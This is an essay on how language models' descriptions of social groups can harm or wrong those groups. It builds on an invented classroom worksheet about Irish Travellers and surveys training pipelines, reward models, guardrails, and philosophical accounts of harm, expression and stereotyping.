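# How generative models' representations of social groups can wrong those groups

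## How a language model comes to describe social groups

A language model is a program that produces text by predicting, one fragment at a time, what comes next. People use language models to write lesson materials, summaries and news copy and to answer everyday questions, and a lot of that text describes groups of people, such as Muslims, deaf people, Nigerians and pensioners. Philosophers and computer scientists have been asking whether such descriptions can wrong the people they describe, and what kind of wrong that would be.

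In this debate, a social group is a set of people whom others class together, or who class themselves together, in ways that affect how others treat them. The usual bases are ethnicity, gender, disability and religion. In *Taxonomizing and Measuring Representational Harms*, a study of software that labels photographs, Katzman, Wang and colleagues (2023) stress that societies construct these groups and that their boundaries keep shifting and remain disputed. A representation is any depiction of such a group in words or pictures, including both outright claims and the choice of what to mention.

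Take an invented case. A teacher in Cork is preparing a lesson for eleven-year-olds and asks an AI assistant for a worksheet paragraph on Irish Travellers, a traditionally nomadic people whom the Irish state recognised as an ethnic group in 2017. The assistant returns this:

> Irish Travellers are a close-knit community known for their strong family values and love of horses. Traditionally they moved from place to place, working as tinsmiths and traders. Today many Travellers live in houses, although some still struggle with education and find it hard to fit in with modern life.

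The teacher reads the paragraph, finds nothing rude or obviously false, and prints thirty copies. That term, thousands of other teachers make much the same request and get much the same paragraph.

These sentences came out of a long production process, and no employee of the company behind the assistant wrote them. A slant can enter at nearly every stage of that process.

### From web pages to a prediction

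Most companies keep their training text secret, but the Allen Institute for AI, an American non-profit, publishes its own. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes each step of preparing it. The researchers began with 252.6 billion documents from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. They removed spam and adult sites, pages that were too short or too long, pages full of symbols or repetition, and everything without English text, which left 38.8 billion. Deleting duplicates cut that to 9.7 billion. A classifier then scored every page for "quality", and the scores helped determine how often a page would appear in training. In the example plotted in the paper, the bottom 40% of pages are left out and the top 5% appear seven times.

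The classifier scored a page's "quality" by how closely the page resembled a set of positive examples, which were mostly chatbot conversations and instructions, plus answers from a Reddit forum for simple explanations. So a bland web article about Travellers probably scores higher than a transcript of an elderly Traveller talking about life on the road, even if nobody involved dislikes Travellers.

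That is a guess about Travellers, but researchers have studied comparable cases. According to *Data Caricatures* (2025), open collections of training text often under-represent and misrepresent African American Language, the varieties of English that many Black Americans speak. In *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (2026), Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues ran four filters over web sentences that mention a gender or a region of origin. One filter was a blocklist of sexual vocabulary, which discards any text containing a listed word. Among sentences caught by at least one of the four filters, the blocklist flagged 76.8% of those about transgender people and 48.5% of those about cisgender people, and 61.4% of those about women and 47.3% of those about men. These figures don't show what proportion of all mentions would be removed. A list of slurs flagged a slightly smaller share of the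 sentences about transgender people than of those about cisgender people, because it contains no trans-related terms.

*What Are They Filtering Out* (2025) reports that quality filters leave most toxic sentences in place but still change who gets mentioned. Mentions of men fell the most in that test, so filters do not always skew the data against the groups one would expect.

Developers then train the model on the remaining text. Given the start of a text, the model assigns a probability to every possible next fragment, and developers adjust its internal numbers to raise the probabilities of the fragments that actually came next. Formally, they maximise the sum of log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁) over trillions of fragments x. After "Irish Travellers are known for", the words "their" and "horses" become likely because writers have put them there. The sum doesn't distinguish between what Travellers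 are like and what people write about them. Settled people vastly outnumber Travellers and have presumably written most of this text, and newspapers cover court cases more readily than weddings. The model could therefore describe Travellers in a lopsided way even if everything in its training text were accurate.

### Training on preferences

After this stage the program continues texts but does not reliably answer requests. Developers train it further, first on example answers and then on comparisons between answers. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), which follows the Olmo recipe, uses 2.1 million example answers, then 150,000 pairs in which one answer is treated as preferred and the other as rejected.

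Elle (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, sets out the classic version. People rank several answers to the same prompt, and a second program, the reward model, learns from the rankings to give any answer a score r. The scores translate into predicted choices:

P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B)))

The formula uses only the difference between the scores. If one worksheet paragraph scores a point above another, the formula predicts that raters will pick it about 73% of the time. Developers then adjust the language model until it tends to produce high-scoring answers.

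A model's description of Travellers therefore depends heavily on the rater who compares two paragraphs about them. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) lists routine factual content among the cases in which raters often have no real preference and give a rating because the task requires one. Such a rater, if they know little about Travellers, is left to judge by how smooth and familiar each paragraph sounds. Sometimes there is no rater. In the experiments reported in *TurnWise* (2026), researchers built preference pairs by labelling GPT-4.1's answer as preferred and the older GPT-3.5 Turbo's as rejected. In such a pair, whatever GPT-4.1 habitually wrote about a group would count as the better description.

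Reward models have their own biases. In *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased*, Ghazaryan and Dönmez (2026) tested 27 of them, partly on short contexts, each paired with a stereotypical and an anti-stereotypical continuation. Leading models scored the anti-stereotypical continuation higher for race and religion, but the stereotypical one higher for gender and occupation. These tendencies nearly cancel when averaged, so a model can have a bias score close to zero and still reward stereotypes about women or nurses. It is not known whether the preference for anti-stereotypical continuations about race extends to a small Irish minority. Elle tested seven older reward models against American opinion surveys and found that the models differed in how closely they matched people's opinions overall but tended to favour the same groups.

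Preference training also makes the output more uniform. *Is the Judge Its Twin* (2026) notes in reviewing earlier work that aligned models, which have gone through this further training, write less varied text than the models they started from. Part of the cause seems to be that human raters favour familiar text. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) cites an experiment by Liu in which training on example answers preserved variety and training on preference pairs reduced it. After the training on preference pairs, a model's repeated answers all meant the same thing on 40 to 79% of the questions in a standard test of truthfulness. This uniformity is no loss when a question has one right answer, but there is no single right description of a people.

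### Rules, filters and the request

Companies write policies about what their products may produce, and many run a separate classifier, or guardrail, over prompts and answers. Meta's Llama Guard, for instance, sorts text into fourteen risk categories based on the company's usage policy. Stranisci and colleagues tested it and two other guardrails the same way as the filters. Llama Guard flagged 38.1% of sentences about transgender people against 21.5% about cisgender people, and 95.9% of those about Central Americans against 26.2% for other regions. Two linguistics students who read 500 of the sentences would have kept 91.3% of what the guardrails flagged. The exact figure deserves little weight, because there were only two readers and the researchers had deliberately oversampled sentences on which the systems disagreed. The result is still a problem for the view that guardrails protect minorities,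 since a guardrail that treats the mention of a group as a warning sign makes it harder to say anything about that group.

Guardrails also miss some biased language because it is courteous or positive. Researchers at Penn State found this when they had models adopt personas, and they call it benevolent bias. Bias filters would not flag "close-knit" or "love of horses."

Training and rules can improve a description too. The published case closest to the worksheet is in Romi.hr's *Does Artificial Intelligence Reinforce Stereotypes Against the Roma*, where a writer asked a chatbot whether Roma are thieves. It answered that high crime rates in some Roma communities are better understood as consequences of poverty and exclusion than as cultural traits. That is a far better answer than raw web text would often supply. But it comes from one conversation, and the hostile question may have prompted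 the careful answer, whereas the teacher in Cork asked nothing hostile.

The request is the last thing to shape the text, and its language alone can change which group the model stereotypes. *Surfacing Subtle Stereotypes* (2025) describes an experiment in which models wrote debate arguments about several groups. On women's rights, Llama 3 attached 85.5% of the stereotypes to Arabs when the prompt was in English, and 70.6% to Indians when it was in Hindi. *SAFARI* (2026) reports how often models from late 2025 endorsed stereotypes that researchers had gathered with African communities. For Ghanaian stereotypes, Claude Opus 4.5's rate rose from 14.1% in English to 29.5% in Akan, and GPT-5.1's rose from 9.3% to 19.5%. For Kenyan stereotypes, switching to Swahili changed the rates little, and slightly lowered them for both of those models. A teacher who asked about Travellers in Irish might get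 a different and possibly worse paragraph than one who asked in English.

### Two kinds of harm

In 2017 Solon Barocas, Kate Crawford, Aaron Shapiro and Hanna Wallach distinguished allocative harms from representational harms, a distinction that most later work uses. An allocative harm occurs when a system unfairly deprives members of a group of opportunities or resources. *The Ethics of AI in Education* (2024) gives the example of a grading system that relied on each school's average and so marked down high-achieving pupils at schools in poor areas. A representational harm lies in how a system depicts a group. Katzman and colleagues write that such outputs affect what people understand and believe about the group, and thereby its standing in society. Their examples include a search engine that returned pornographic sites for "Black girls" but not for "white girls".

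Software that pushed Traveller children down a ranking of applicants to a secondary school would cause allocative harm. The worksheet withholds nothing from anyone, so any harm it does is representational. A table from a talk Crawford gave that year, reproduced in *Bias I*, describes allocative harms as immediate, discrete and easy to quantify, and representational harms as long-term, diffuse and difficult to formalise. The two are connected, because a child who learns from a worksheet that Travellers struggle with education may one day sit on an admissions panel. But *Characteristics of Harmful Text* (2022) argues that representational harms can do damage even when no one loses a job or school place as a result.

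*Taxonomizing Representational Harms using Speech Act Theory* (Corvi, Washington and colleagues, 2025) criticizes researchers for using "harm" sometimes to mean what a system produces and sometimes to mean the effects on people. The worksheet paragraph is itself the harm in the first sense, but in the second sense the harm depends on what the thirty children come to believe. In either sense, a harm is a wrong only if someone failed to get what others owed them.

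### Wronging people as knowers

In a 2007 book, the philosopher Miranda Fricker defined epistemic injustice as "a wrong done to someone specifically in their capacity as a knower" and distinguished two forms of it.

Testimonial injustice happens when a hearer gives a speaker too little credibility because of prejudice about who the speaker is. In *Epistemic Injustice in Generative AI*, Kay, Kasirzadeh and Mohamed (2024) give the example of Flint, Michigan, where officials kept dismissing residents who reported foul and discoloured tap water until academic investigators found lead in it.

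Hermeneutical injustice happens when people cannot understand or communicate an important experience because their group had too little part in making shared concepts. Kay and colleagues give the example of transgender people in societies with no common understanding of how gender can vary. Others misread their experience, and they may lose access to healthcare or housing as a result.

Critics say Fricker should have drawn more on Black feminist writers who had written about the same subject before her. Patricia Hill Collins had written about knowledge that Black women gain from lived experience and test in dialogue, and Kimberlé Crenshaw had written about people affected by racism and sexism at once. Hummel (2026), in *Privilege Under Review*, quotes the philosopher Rachel McKinnon, who finds a "deep irony" in the habit of starting the discussion with Fricker. Kay and colleagues accept the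 criticism but still build on Fricker's framework, as most writers on AI do.

### What changes when no one wrote it

If a newspaper columnist had written the worksheet paragraph out of a mild and unexamined prejudice against Travellers, readers would know whose view it was. Another columnist might answer it the next week, and a Traveller could write to the editor to ask what the columnist meant by "modern life".

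The generated paragraph reaches thousands of classrooms without an alternative beside it. A teacher who distrusts it and tries another company's assistant may get a similar paragraph. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* cites earlier work finding that different models give similar answers to open-ended questions. Applying this to the worksheet is an inference, since the finding does not specifically concern descriptions of groups. The paragraph also has no distinctive voice, which readers easily take for neutrality. University College Dublin reported in 2025 on people in Ireland and India who looked up LGBTQIA+ politicians with either Google or ChatGPT. ChatGPT gave more wrong answers, including some invented politicians, yet people were more likely to trust it. The model was GPT-3.5, which is long out of date, so its errors are weak evidence about current assistants, but the trust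 may well have persisted. Children could be even more exposed. In Irish Tech News, researchers warn that children are more easily influenced and more inclined to treat technology as human, and call for studies to measure the effect.

A national textbook also reaches many readers with the same content in a neutral tone, but it has authors, a publisher and editions, so a Traveller organisation can quote page 43 and demand a correction. The generated worksheet exists in thousands of slightly different versions, and no one chose its words. The company did not write them, the teacher only asked for them, and the people whose web pages shaped them were writing something else. Fricker describes prejudice as involving a person's emotional investment in a belief, and it is not obvious that a program predicting the next word has such an investment.

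What, if anything, is wrong with a paragraph like this one, even though it is polite and may contain no false sentence? And can theories that philosophers developed for human speakers and hearers explain what is wrong with it, when it has a reader but apparently no speaker?

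## What makes a description a wrong, and to whom

Harming a group is different from wronging it, but a lot of writing on AI confuses the two, and people who object to a description of a group usually call it harmful. Diberardino, Baleshta and Stark (2024), in *Algorithmic Harms and Algorithmic Wrongs*, take the distinction from the legal philosopher Joel Feinberg. For Feinberg, you harm someone when you set back one of their interests, meaning anything in which they have a stake, such as their health or income, and you wrong someone when you treat them in a way you cannot morally defend.

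Suppose a company has good reason to cut staff, and a program correctly identifies the job that has to go. Losing that job may badly harm the employee, but nobody has wronged them. Now suppose a company's hiring software rejects a qualified applicant because of their ethnicity. The applicant disliked the company, has gladly accepted a job elsewhere and would have turned this one down. The rejection wronged them even though it left them no worse off.

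Diberardino and colleagues point out that a wrong often brings heavier duties to put things right than harm alone does. If the worksheet paragraph about Irish Travellers only does harm, the company behind the assistant might weigh that against the product's usefulness, but if it wrongs Travellers, someone owes them redress. Philosophers have looked for the wrong in a description's effects, in what it expresses, and in people's beliefs about the group.

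### Effects on standing

Engelmann and Susser (2026), in *From Fair Representation to Just Recognition in Generative AI*, judge a depiction of a group by its effects. They consider it unjust when it helps to lower the members' standing relative to other people's. They borrow this test from the political philosopher Nancy Fraser, who holds that a just society lets all its adult members deal with one another as peers. For that, people need enough money to join in social life, and public norms must not mark some kinds of people as lesser. Fraser's example of someone who has the money but is still treated as lesser is a Black Wall Street banker who can't get a taxi.

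Inaccuracy alone does not make a description a wrong. A worksheet that put a Traveller horse fair in the wrong month would be mistaken, but it would not wrong Travellers. Fraser thinks norms can lower people's standing by attributing too much difference to them or by ignoring what is distinctive about them. The paragraph from Cork arguably does the first, since horses, tinsmithing and trouble with modern life make Travellers sound like people from another century.

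Whether a description lowers anyone's standing is a hard empirical question. Chien and Danks (2024), in *Beyond Behaviorist Representational Harms*, searched Google Scholar and a large computer science library for work on representational harm and found nine recurring types, including stereotyping, derogatory language and erasure. All but one, denying people the chance to identify themselves, were defined in terms of observable behaviour by individuals or by society at large. Chien and Danks say that their survey was not comprehensive, so it is better evidence that researchers define these harms by behaviour than of how common the practice is.

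Chien and Danks object that these definitions leave out what happens in the reader's mind. A biased text may change how someone thinks or feels, and they may then behave differently, but they may also shrug it off. Chien and Danks would count the mental change as the harm and the behaviour as a symptom. They would therefore measure things like stress, social anxiety, conflict within and between groups, and how many options people consider for themselves. Psychologists already have questionnaires for much of this, such as the Social Phobia Inventory and the Perceived Cohesion Scale. In one worked example, a user chats with ChatGPT about famous footballers and the first answer associates stardom with men. Chien and Danks suggest measuring the user's sense of their own competence before and after such a conversation, using an existing four-item scale.

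They acknowledge that surveys after every chat would irritate users and skew the answers, and that some effects could take years or decades to appear. Researchers would often have to rely on behaviour as indirect evidence of what had changed in people's minds. A study of the worksheet might ask Traveller pupils how they feel about school, and settled pupils whom they would like to sit beside, both before the lesson and some months after it.

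Even perfect measurements of representational harm would not show that anyone had done wrong. Chien and Danks imagine an assistant that used to depict computer scientists only as white or Asian men and now depicts a wider range of people. Some men may find it slightly harder to picture themselves in the job, which counts as a representational harm under Chien and Danks's definition. But these men had no right to the advantage they lost, so the change may well be permissible.

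Whether the worksheet harmed Travellers also depends on what we compare it with. If the teacher would otherwise have photocopied a hostile page from an old encyclopaedia, the worksheet left Travellers better off than they would have been, so by a simple comparison it did them no harm. The philosopher Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen, who defends a harm-based account of discrimination, has considered comparing what happened with what would have happened if everyone else had acted permissibly from then on. That might give the right verdict on the worksheet. But to use it, we must already know which descriptions of Travellers are permissible, which is what we were supposed to work out from their effects.

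A more basic objection comes from wrongs that have no bad effects. *Harmless Discrimination*, a philosophy paper directed at Lippert-Rasmussen's account, describes Helen, an admissions officer at Cambridge who dislikes being around dark-skinned students but believes she mustn't harm them. She rejects them and uses her connections to get each one an extra place at Oxford. The applicants like both universities equally, and Helen hides her conduct so well that it doesn't encourage racism in anyone else. She leaves no one worse off, but she still wrongs the applicants.

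A defender of the effects view could reply that the affront to the applicants' dignity is itself a harm. The paper argues, I think rightly, that almost any wrong would then count as a harm, and the effects view would no longer differ from its rivals. But the paper traces the wrong to Helen's reasons, and nobody had a reason like hers for writing "love of horses". Her case is therefore a serious problem for the effects view of how people treat each other, but a smaller one for the effects view of generated text.

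### What the words express

According to Times Higher Education's review of *When is Discrimination Wrong?*, its author, the legal philosopher Deborah Hellman, thinks discrimination is wrong when it demeans people, whatever the discriminator intended. An act demeans people when it conveys that they do not deserve equal concern, and Hellman thinks it can do this only if it draws on a history of cruel or unfair treatment. In the review's example, an admissions officer rejects applicants whose first names begin with D because research links that initial to D grades. This is unfair to an applicant named David, but it doesn't demean him, because there is no history of contempt for people whose names begin with D.

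Travellers have such a history. In the 1960s the Irish government set out to absorb them into the settled population, and officials treated their way of life as a problem to solve. Writing that Travellers "find it hard to fit in with modern life" echoes that official view, which the same words would not do if written about retired bankers.

Anderson and Pildes give a more general account in *Expressive Theories of Law* (2000). An action or statement expresses a state of mind when it makes that state recognisable, even if nobody involved is in that state. Musicians who feel cheerful can play sad music. Lawmakers who deny Black people the vote express contempt for them, even if each lawmaker feels none and only wants to please white voters. The theory is attractive for generated text because it allows words to express contempt or condescension whether or not anyone feels it.

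Blackburn (2001), in *Group Minds and Expressive Harm*, quotes a definition on which a person suffers expressive harm when "treated according to principles that express negative or inappropriate attitudes toward her". She need not suffer any damage or even notice the treatment. If the harm depended on her reaction, thick-skinned people could never be victims, and thin-skinned people could be victims of innocent remarks.

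Blackburn broadly sympathises with the theory but finds two faults in it that matter here. One is that many slights don't involve acting on a principle. Teenagers who shout to a friend in the street at midnight are inconsiderate because they haven't thought about the neighbours. A company that never thought about Travellers while building its assistant is in much the same position.

The other fault is a contradiction. Anderson and Pildes hold that people can express attitudes they are unaware of, but they also hold, following the philosopher Margaret Gilbert, that a group has an attitude only if its members openly commit themselves to it together. A company can hardly do that without knowing it, so on this account of groups the company behind the assistant probably has no attitude to Travellers to express.

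Blackburn mentions that words can express an attitude by convention, as when someone calls a person wonderful while privately detesting him. Anderson and Pildes do not take this approach. It would allow the worksheet to be condescending even though nobody condescended. This preserves the idea that the paragraph expresses something, but it makes the wrong harder to explain. People mind expressions of contempt largely because they mean that someone holds them in contempt. If nobody does, a defender of the expressive view has to either identify a wrongdoer or show that a wrong can exist without one.

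### Beliefs that wrong people

The philosophers Rima Basu and Mark Schroeder think that people can wrong each other by their beliefs alone. In their best-known example, someone with a drinking problem who has been sober for eight months goes to a reception, where a guest spills wine on their sleeve. At home their spouse smells the wine and concludes that they have started drinking again. Basu and Schroeder hold that the spouse wrongs the person who stayed sober, and should apologize, even if the spouse never acts on the belief. Basu extends the idea to race, arguing that a waiter who expects a Black diner to leave a small tip because of statistics about tipping wrongs the diner even if the tip turns out to be small.

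The usual objection is that beliefs should follow the evidence. The spouse smelled wine, which is good evidence, and people can't choose their beliefs as they choose their actions. Basu and Schroeder reply that moral stakes raise the amount of evidence a person needs, so the spouse should have asked before concluding anything so hurtful. This reply is good where asking is easy, but much less convincing where the evidence is already overwhelming, because it then seems to forbid people to believe what they have every reason to think true.

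The worksheet raises a further difficulty. If the wrong consists in holding a belief, the children commit most of it, though they are the least to blame. It is disputed whether language models have beliefs, but the thirty pupils certainly do. A boy who goes home convinced that the Traveller girl two desks away must be bad at school may well wrong her, but he is eleven and got the idea from a sheet his teacher handed him.

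### The paragraph that nobody reads

Suppose the assistant generates its paragraph about Travellers, but the teacher's laptop crashes before anyone sees it and no copy survives. Has anything happened to Travellers?

Corvi and colleagues seem committed to answering yes. They treat representational harm as an effect of what a system does with words. This effect, which they call entrenchment, is that a harmful social hierarchy becomes more firmly fixed in the world. Yet they hold that it occurs when the system generates its output. They argue that reproducing a depiction that involves such a hierarchy already entrenches it, while people's beliefs may change then or later.

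They do not think every mention of a disadvantaged group has this effect. "Gay people may experience discrimination in their professional or social circles" brings a hierarchy to the foreground without entrenching it. To entrench it, a statement must also present the hierarchy as right, supply a reason for it, encourage people to act on it or try to redraw it. "Gay people are weird" supplies a reason. The last sentence of the worksheet falls between these examples. "Struggle with education" could only describe a disadvantage, but "find it hard to fit in with modern life" comes close to explaining the disadvantage by what Travellers are like. So the worksheet's paragraph probably meets their conditions.

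The difficulty comes from Corvi and colleagues' own theory of meaning. They argue that a language model has no intentions, so the meaning of its output depends on how a human reader takes it. Nobody read the paragraph on the crashed laptop, so if its meaning depends on a reader, it cannot have given anybody a reason for anything, and it has not entrenched anything. They might answer that in an ordinary chat someone reads the words almost as soon as they appear, so generation and reading happen at practically the same moment. That is fair, and their classification of outputs still holds. But this answer depends on someone reading the words, so they should drop the claim about generation.

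An expressive theorist could instead defend the claim by arguing that the harm occurs at the time and place of the expressive act, whatever happens afterwards, which is how Blackburn reads Anderson and Pildes. *Harmless Discrimination* offers a case that seems to support this. An employee votes against a job candidate because of her skin colour, knowing that his colleagues have already agreed to appoint her. His vote changes nothing, but it still wrongs her. If he had no such motive and ticked the wrong box by accident, it would be hard to find any wrong, and the paragraph on the crashed laptop is more like that accidental vote.

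So none of these arguments shows that the unread paragraph wrongs anyone. It is still evidence that the model will probably write something similar for the next teacher who asks. A company that knows this and does nothing may be wronging Travellers by exposing them to the risk. But that is a complaint about the company's conduct, and it would hold even if this paragraph had never been written.

Suppose the same paragraph appears in a workbook that a million pupils read over several years. If entrenchment happened at generation, the paragraph would cause no more entrenchment in the workbook than it did on the crashed laptop, because the model generated it once in each case. Corvi and colleagues can add the later effects on the pupils' beliefs, but those effects then account for nearly all the difference between the two cases.

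The number of readers matters even if the effect on each one is tiny. Suppose, for illustration, that the paragraph makes one reader in a thousand treat Travellers worse later in life. In a class of thirty, it most likely changes nobody. Among a million readers, it changes about a thousand, some of whom will become teachers, landlords and police officers. Chien and Danks make a similar point about job applications. A very small drop in each person's likelihood of applying might call for no response, while the total across a group might call for a large one. They add that a person whom a chatbot strongly discourages has been harmed even if the figures for the group do not change.

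This makes it hard to judge the teacher in Cork, who handed out thirty sheets and most likely made no difference. The company is better placed to see the total and change it.

### The group and its members

Does the paragraph wrong Irish Travellers as a group, or only individual Travellers? A court can hold a view that none of its judges holds privately, because the judges have committed themselves to it together. An ethnic group has made no such commitment, and nobody becomes a Traveller by agreeing to one. A group may still have claims of its own, since a victim need not be able to form opinions, but the lack of a joint commitment makes it harder to say what the group would be owed beyond what its members are owed.

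Fraser's test concerns people who meet as peers, which suggests that individual members have the claims because they belong to the group. The standing of Travellers as a group matters because it affects how people treat every Traveller in shops and classrooms. On this reading, the paragraph wrongs Travellers in the way that a strike inconveniences commuters, as individuals.

Some Travellers will like the paragraph. A woman who breeds horses, for example, might be pleased to see them in a school worksheet for once. Diberardino and colleagues note that people sometimes adapt to bad circumstances and stop noticing a loss that others can see. That may be true of her, but settled people should be slow to say so, because she may have judged the paragraph correctly. Her opinion is good evidence of how the words come across to Travellers. She can also let go of any complaint of her own, but not that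 of her cousin, a solicitor who has never owned a horse and whose clients keep asking about them.

Other members will never hear of the paragraph. An old man in Tuam can still lose by it if a former pupil, now running a pub, refuses to serve him because of it, even if he never learns why. If ignorance protected people from wrongs, companies could avoid wronging a group by hiding their products' output from its members. If no reader ever treats the old man differently, nothing has happened to him on the effects view, but on the expressive view the paragraph may still have slighted him. *Harmless Discrimination* describes a comparable case, in which a philosopher loses interest in her own book and never learns that a colleague has destroyed the manuscript. According to the paper, philosophers are likely to disagree about whether that harms her. She at least lost a real achievement, while it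 is much less clear what the old man has lost.

Travellers have organisations that can complain on their behalf. Adults who cannot read are less able to object. Charities work for them, but many of these adults hide the difficulty even from their families, and none of them can read a worksheet on illiteracy to check it. Blackburn suggests, as a rough formula, that an expressive harm is anything that gives someone who cares about its target a reason to protest. That reason can exist even when nobody is in a position to protest, so a group with no organisation to complain for it can still be wronged.

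Engelmann and Susser think that people must settle by public argument whether a depiction lowers a group's standing, and that no metric can settle it. This is a problem for their view when a group cannot join the argument, because the group will tend to lose and the wrong will be harder to establish. Yet being unable to take part as an equal is exactly what Fraser's test condemns. Engelmann and Susser see part of the problem, noting that companies that consult communities may still control whom they invite and whether anything changes as a result.

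Even when a group has spokespeople, its members disagree, and powerful ones may speak for the rest. Fraser would reject a group's demand for recognition if meeting it would subordinate some of the group's members. Her example is a religious minority that wants recognition for practices that undermine women's equality. By that standard, a description of Travellers could wrong Traveller women even if the most prominent Travellers approved it.

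### Offence and unflattering truth

Feinberg regarded offence as unpleasant but not necessarily harmful, so he would agree with much of the objection that most of this comes down to hurt feelings, and that hurt feelings are not wrongs. According to Diberardino and colleagues, offence becomes a harm only when it is reasonable, which depends on things like how long the cause lasts, whether the person can get away from it and whether they went looking for it. A Traveller child who has to fill in the worksheet, for example, can't get away from it.

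Still, taking offence does little to show that someone has been wronged. A settled parent might be offended by a worksheet that mentioned discrimination against Travellers without being wronged by it. Hellman also denies that something demeans a group just because the group feels demeaned. But the feeling is a reason to look again at the words.

Accurate but unflattering statements are harder to judge. One example is that Travellers leave school earlier, on average, than other people in Ireland. Schroeder holds that a belief can wrong someone only if it is false, and the same might seem true of statements. Chien and Danks allow that depicting people with less education as less creditworthy may be permissible as a description of the economy, and useful to anyone trying to widen access to credit. Similarly, a Traveller organisation campaigning for better schooling needs the figures on early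 leaving.

Engelmann and Susser reply with Safiya Noble's finding that image searches for "doctors" returned mostly men and searches for "nurses" mostly women. The results were roughly accurate for the United States. Engelmann and Susser think the results arguably still helped keep women's status lower, though they accept that there are reasonable arguments against altering such results.

Defenders of unflattering truths are right that a true statement doesn't wrong a group merely because its members would rather not hear it. They can still accept that a selection of true statements may wrong a group by what it leaves out. The figure on early leaving reads differently beside a sentence about the separate classes in which Irish schools once taught Traveller children, so a worksheet that omits that sentence may wrong Travellers even if everything in it is true. The assistant didn't give the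 teacher a figure, but wrote that "some still struggle with education". That is true of some members of every group, yet pupils will think they have learned something about Travellers.

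## Stereotyping: generalisations about groups, true and false

Someone who objects to the worksheet on Irish Travellers will probably say that it stereotypes them. Philosophers and linguists define "stereotype" in different ways, and they disagree most about whether a stereotype has to be false. If it does, the company behind the assistant can defend "love of horses" by finding enough Travellers who love horses.

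### Three definitions

*Stereotypes And Stereotyping* (Blum, 2004) defines a stereotype as a false or misleading generalisation about a group, held in a way that makes it largely immune to evidence. Someone who grew up hearing that Midwesterners are unfriendly, but drops the idea after going there and meeting the usual mixture of people, had a false belief rather than a stereotype. Blum contrasts this person with Jim, who has met a few dishonest Finnish-Americans and now expects the rest to be dishonest. When Jim meets an honest one, he doubts that person's honesty or makes an exception, and does not change his view of the group.

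Blum locates this resistance in the person rather than the generalisation, which makes the definition hard to apply to generated text, because the assistant can produce its paragraph without anyone holding a view of Travellers. But one form of resistance Blum lists is accepting counterevidence in the moment and then carrying on with the same stereotype, and an assistant can do something very similar. If the teacher in Cork complains that the paragraph is a cliché, the assistant will most likely apologise and write a better one, but the next teacher, in a new conversation, will get a paragraph with the horses in it again.

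The philosopher Erin Beeghly drops both of Blum's conditions. *What is a Stereotype?* (2015) defends a descriptive view, on which people stereotype when they judge someone by a generalisation about a group, whether or not they do anything wrong. Critics object that "you're stereotyping" is normally an accusation. Beeghly thinks it is better to leave the accusation out of the definition, because some stereotyping is very likely neither immoral nor irrational. Her later essay *What's Wrong with Stereotypes?* draws on Patricia Hill Collins to describe cultural stereotypes as controlling images, which help to regulate how a group's members live and how others treat them. Images produced by a program could also have this effect.

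Corvi and colleagues define stereotyping as using words to present the members of a group as sharing a trait that sets them apart from other people, and to treat that trait as a mark of real membership. Their example is "Gay men are not very masculine", which implies that a masculine gay man is less of a gay man. Such statements can be hostile, neutral or admiring.

The condition about real membership separates stereotyping from demeaning. On their definition, a demeaning statement disempowers a group by setting it apart from others but does not treat any trait as a mark of real membership. "Obviously bisexuals are messed up" is demeaning rather than stereotyping because it doesn't suggest that a contented bisexual person isn't really bisexual. Orders and threats can also demean people, whereas stereotyping usually takes the form of an assertion.

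By this test, "love of horses" stereotypes Travellers, because it makes a Traveller who finds horses boring seem less of a Traveller. "Find it hard to fit in with modern life" is harder to classify. It is demeaning because it sets Travellers apart as people who are failing at something. It also stereotypes them if readers take it to mean that a Traveller with a mortgage and an office job is no longer a real Traveller.

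Corvi and colleagues don't keep to the distinction themselves. Their list of demeaning statements includes "They're not a real [social group member]", which is only about real membership. It also includes praise for a group's bravery in the face of adversity, although they say in a footnote that glorifying a group is stereotyping. Blum draws the line elsewhere, between images that attribute a trait to a group and images that merely insult it, such as Mickey Rooney's buck-toothed Asian character in *Breakfast at Tiffany's*. On that view, "bisexuals are messed up" could well be a stereotype, since it attributes a trait. So two researchers who count stereotypes in the same model's output may get different totals because they define stereotypes differently.

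### Sentences that exceptions do not refute

Many stereotypes take the form "Ks are F", with no "all", "most" or "some" in front. Linguists call such sentences generics, and they behave oddly. People accept "mosquitoes carry malaria", although fewer than 1% of mosquitoes do, as Cilleruelo Calderón, Allaway and colleagues (2024) point out in *Generics are puzzling. Can language models find the missing piece?* Yet most books are paperbacks and "books are paperbacks" still sounds false, according to Peters and Ojea Quintana (2024), in *Are Generics and Negativity about Social Groups Common on Social Media?*

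The philosopher Sarah-Jane Leslie explains this by distinguishing several kinds of generic. Some report what most members are like ("ravens are black"). Others report something characteristic that only a minority has, as with "ducks lay eggs", and others again report something dangerous or striking, as with malaria. Ariel Cohen, another theorist of generics, uses proportions instead. Cohen's absolute generics are true if at least half of the Ks are F, and relative generics are true if Ks are F more often than other things are:

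- absolute: P(F | K) ≥ 0.5
- relative: P(F | K) > P(F | not K)

Suppose that 4% of the members of some group, the Ks, have a criminal conviction, compared with 2% of everyone else. "Ks are criminals" is then false as an absolute generic, because 96% of Ks have no conviction, but true as a relative generic, because Ks are more likely than other people to have one.

A single Traveller who doesn't love horses refutes "all Travellers love horses" but not the generic "Travellers love horses", because generics allow exceptions. When challenged, a speaker can always retreat to a weaker reading, but readers tend to assume a stronger one. Peters and Ojea Quintana cite experiments from 2010 in which people accepted generics on evidence about only some members of a group, yet took them to apply to every member.

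Cilleruelo Calderón and colleagues looked for the same tendency in language models. They put "all", "most", "some" or nothing in front of a sentence and measured which opening made the trait easiest for the model to predict. For a sentence whose trait consists of the fragments in a set P, they computed the average surprisal:

H = −(1/|P|) Σ log p(tᵢ | t₁, …, tᵢ₋₁)

The opening with the lowest H fits best. In ordinary text, close to 20% of generics fitted "some" best. The researchers then tested Mistral-7B, a small open model from 2023, on 504 stereotypes. Negative stereotypes fitted "all" best, and positive ones fitted "most" best. Changing "Ks are" to "people who are K" moved the negative stereotypes about real groups towards "some".

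Further training to follow instructions also made the model favour "all" less for real groups. For invented groups, as in "craguils are murderers", the trained model still favoured "all" a good deal, even with the "people who are" wording. Perhaps the training reduced familiar prejudices without changing the general pattern. However, the test measures how predictable wording is to a model, not what the model writes for users.

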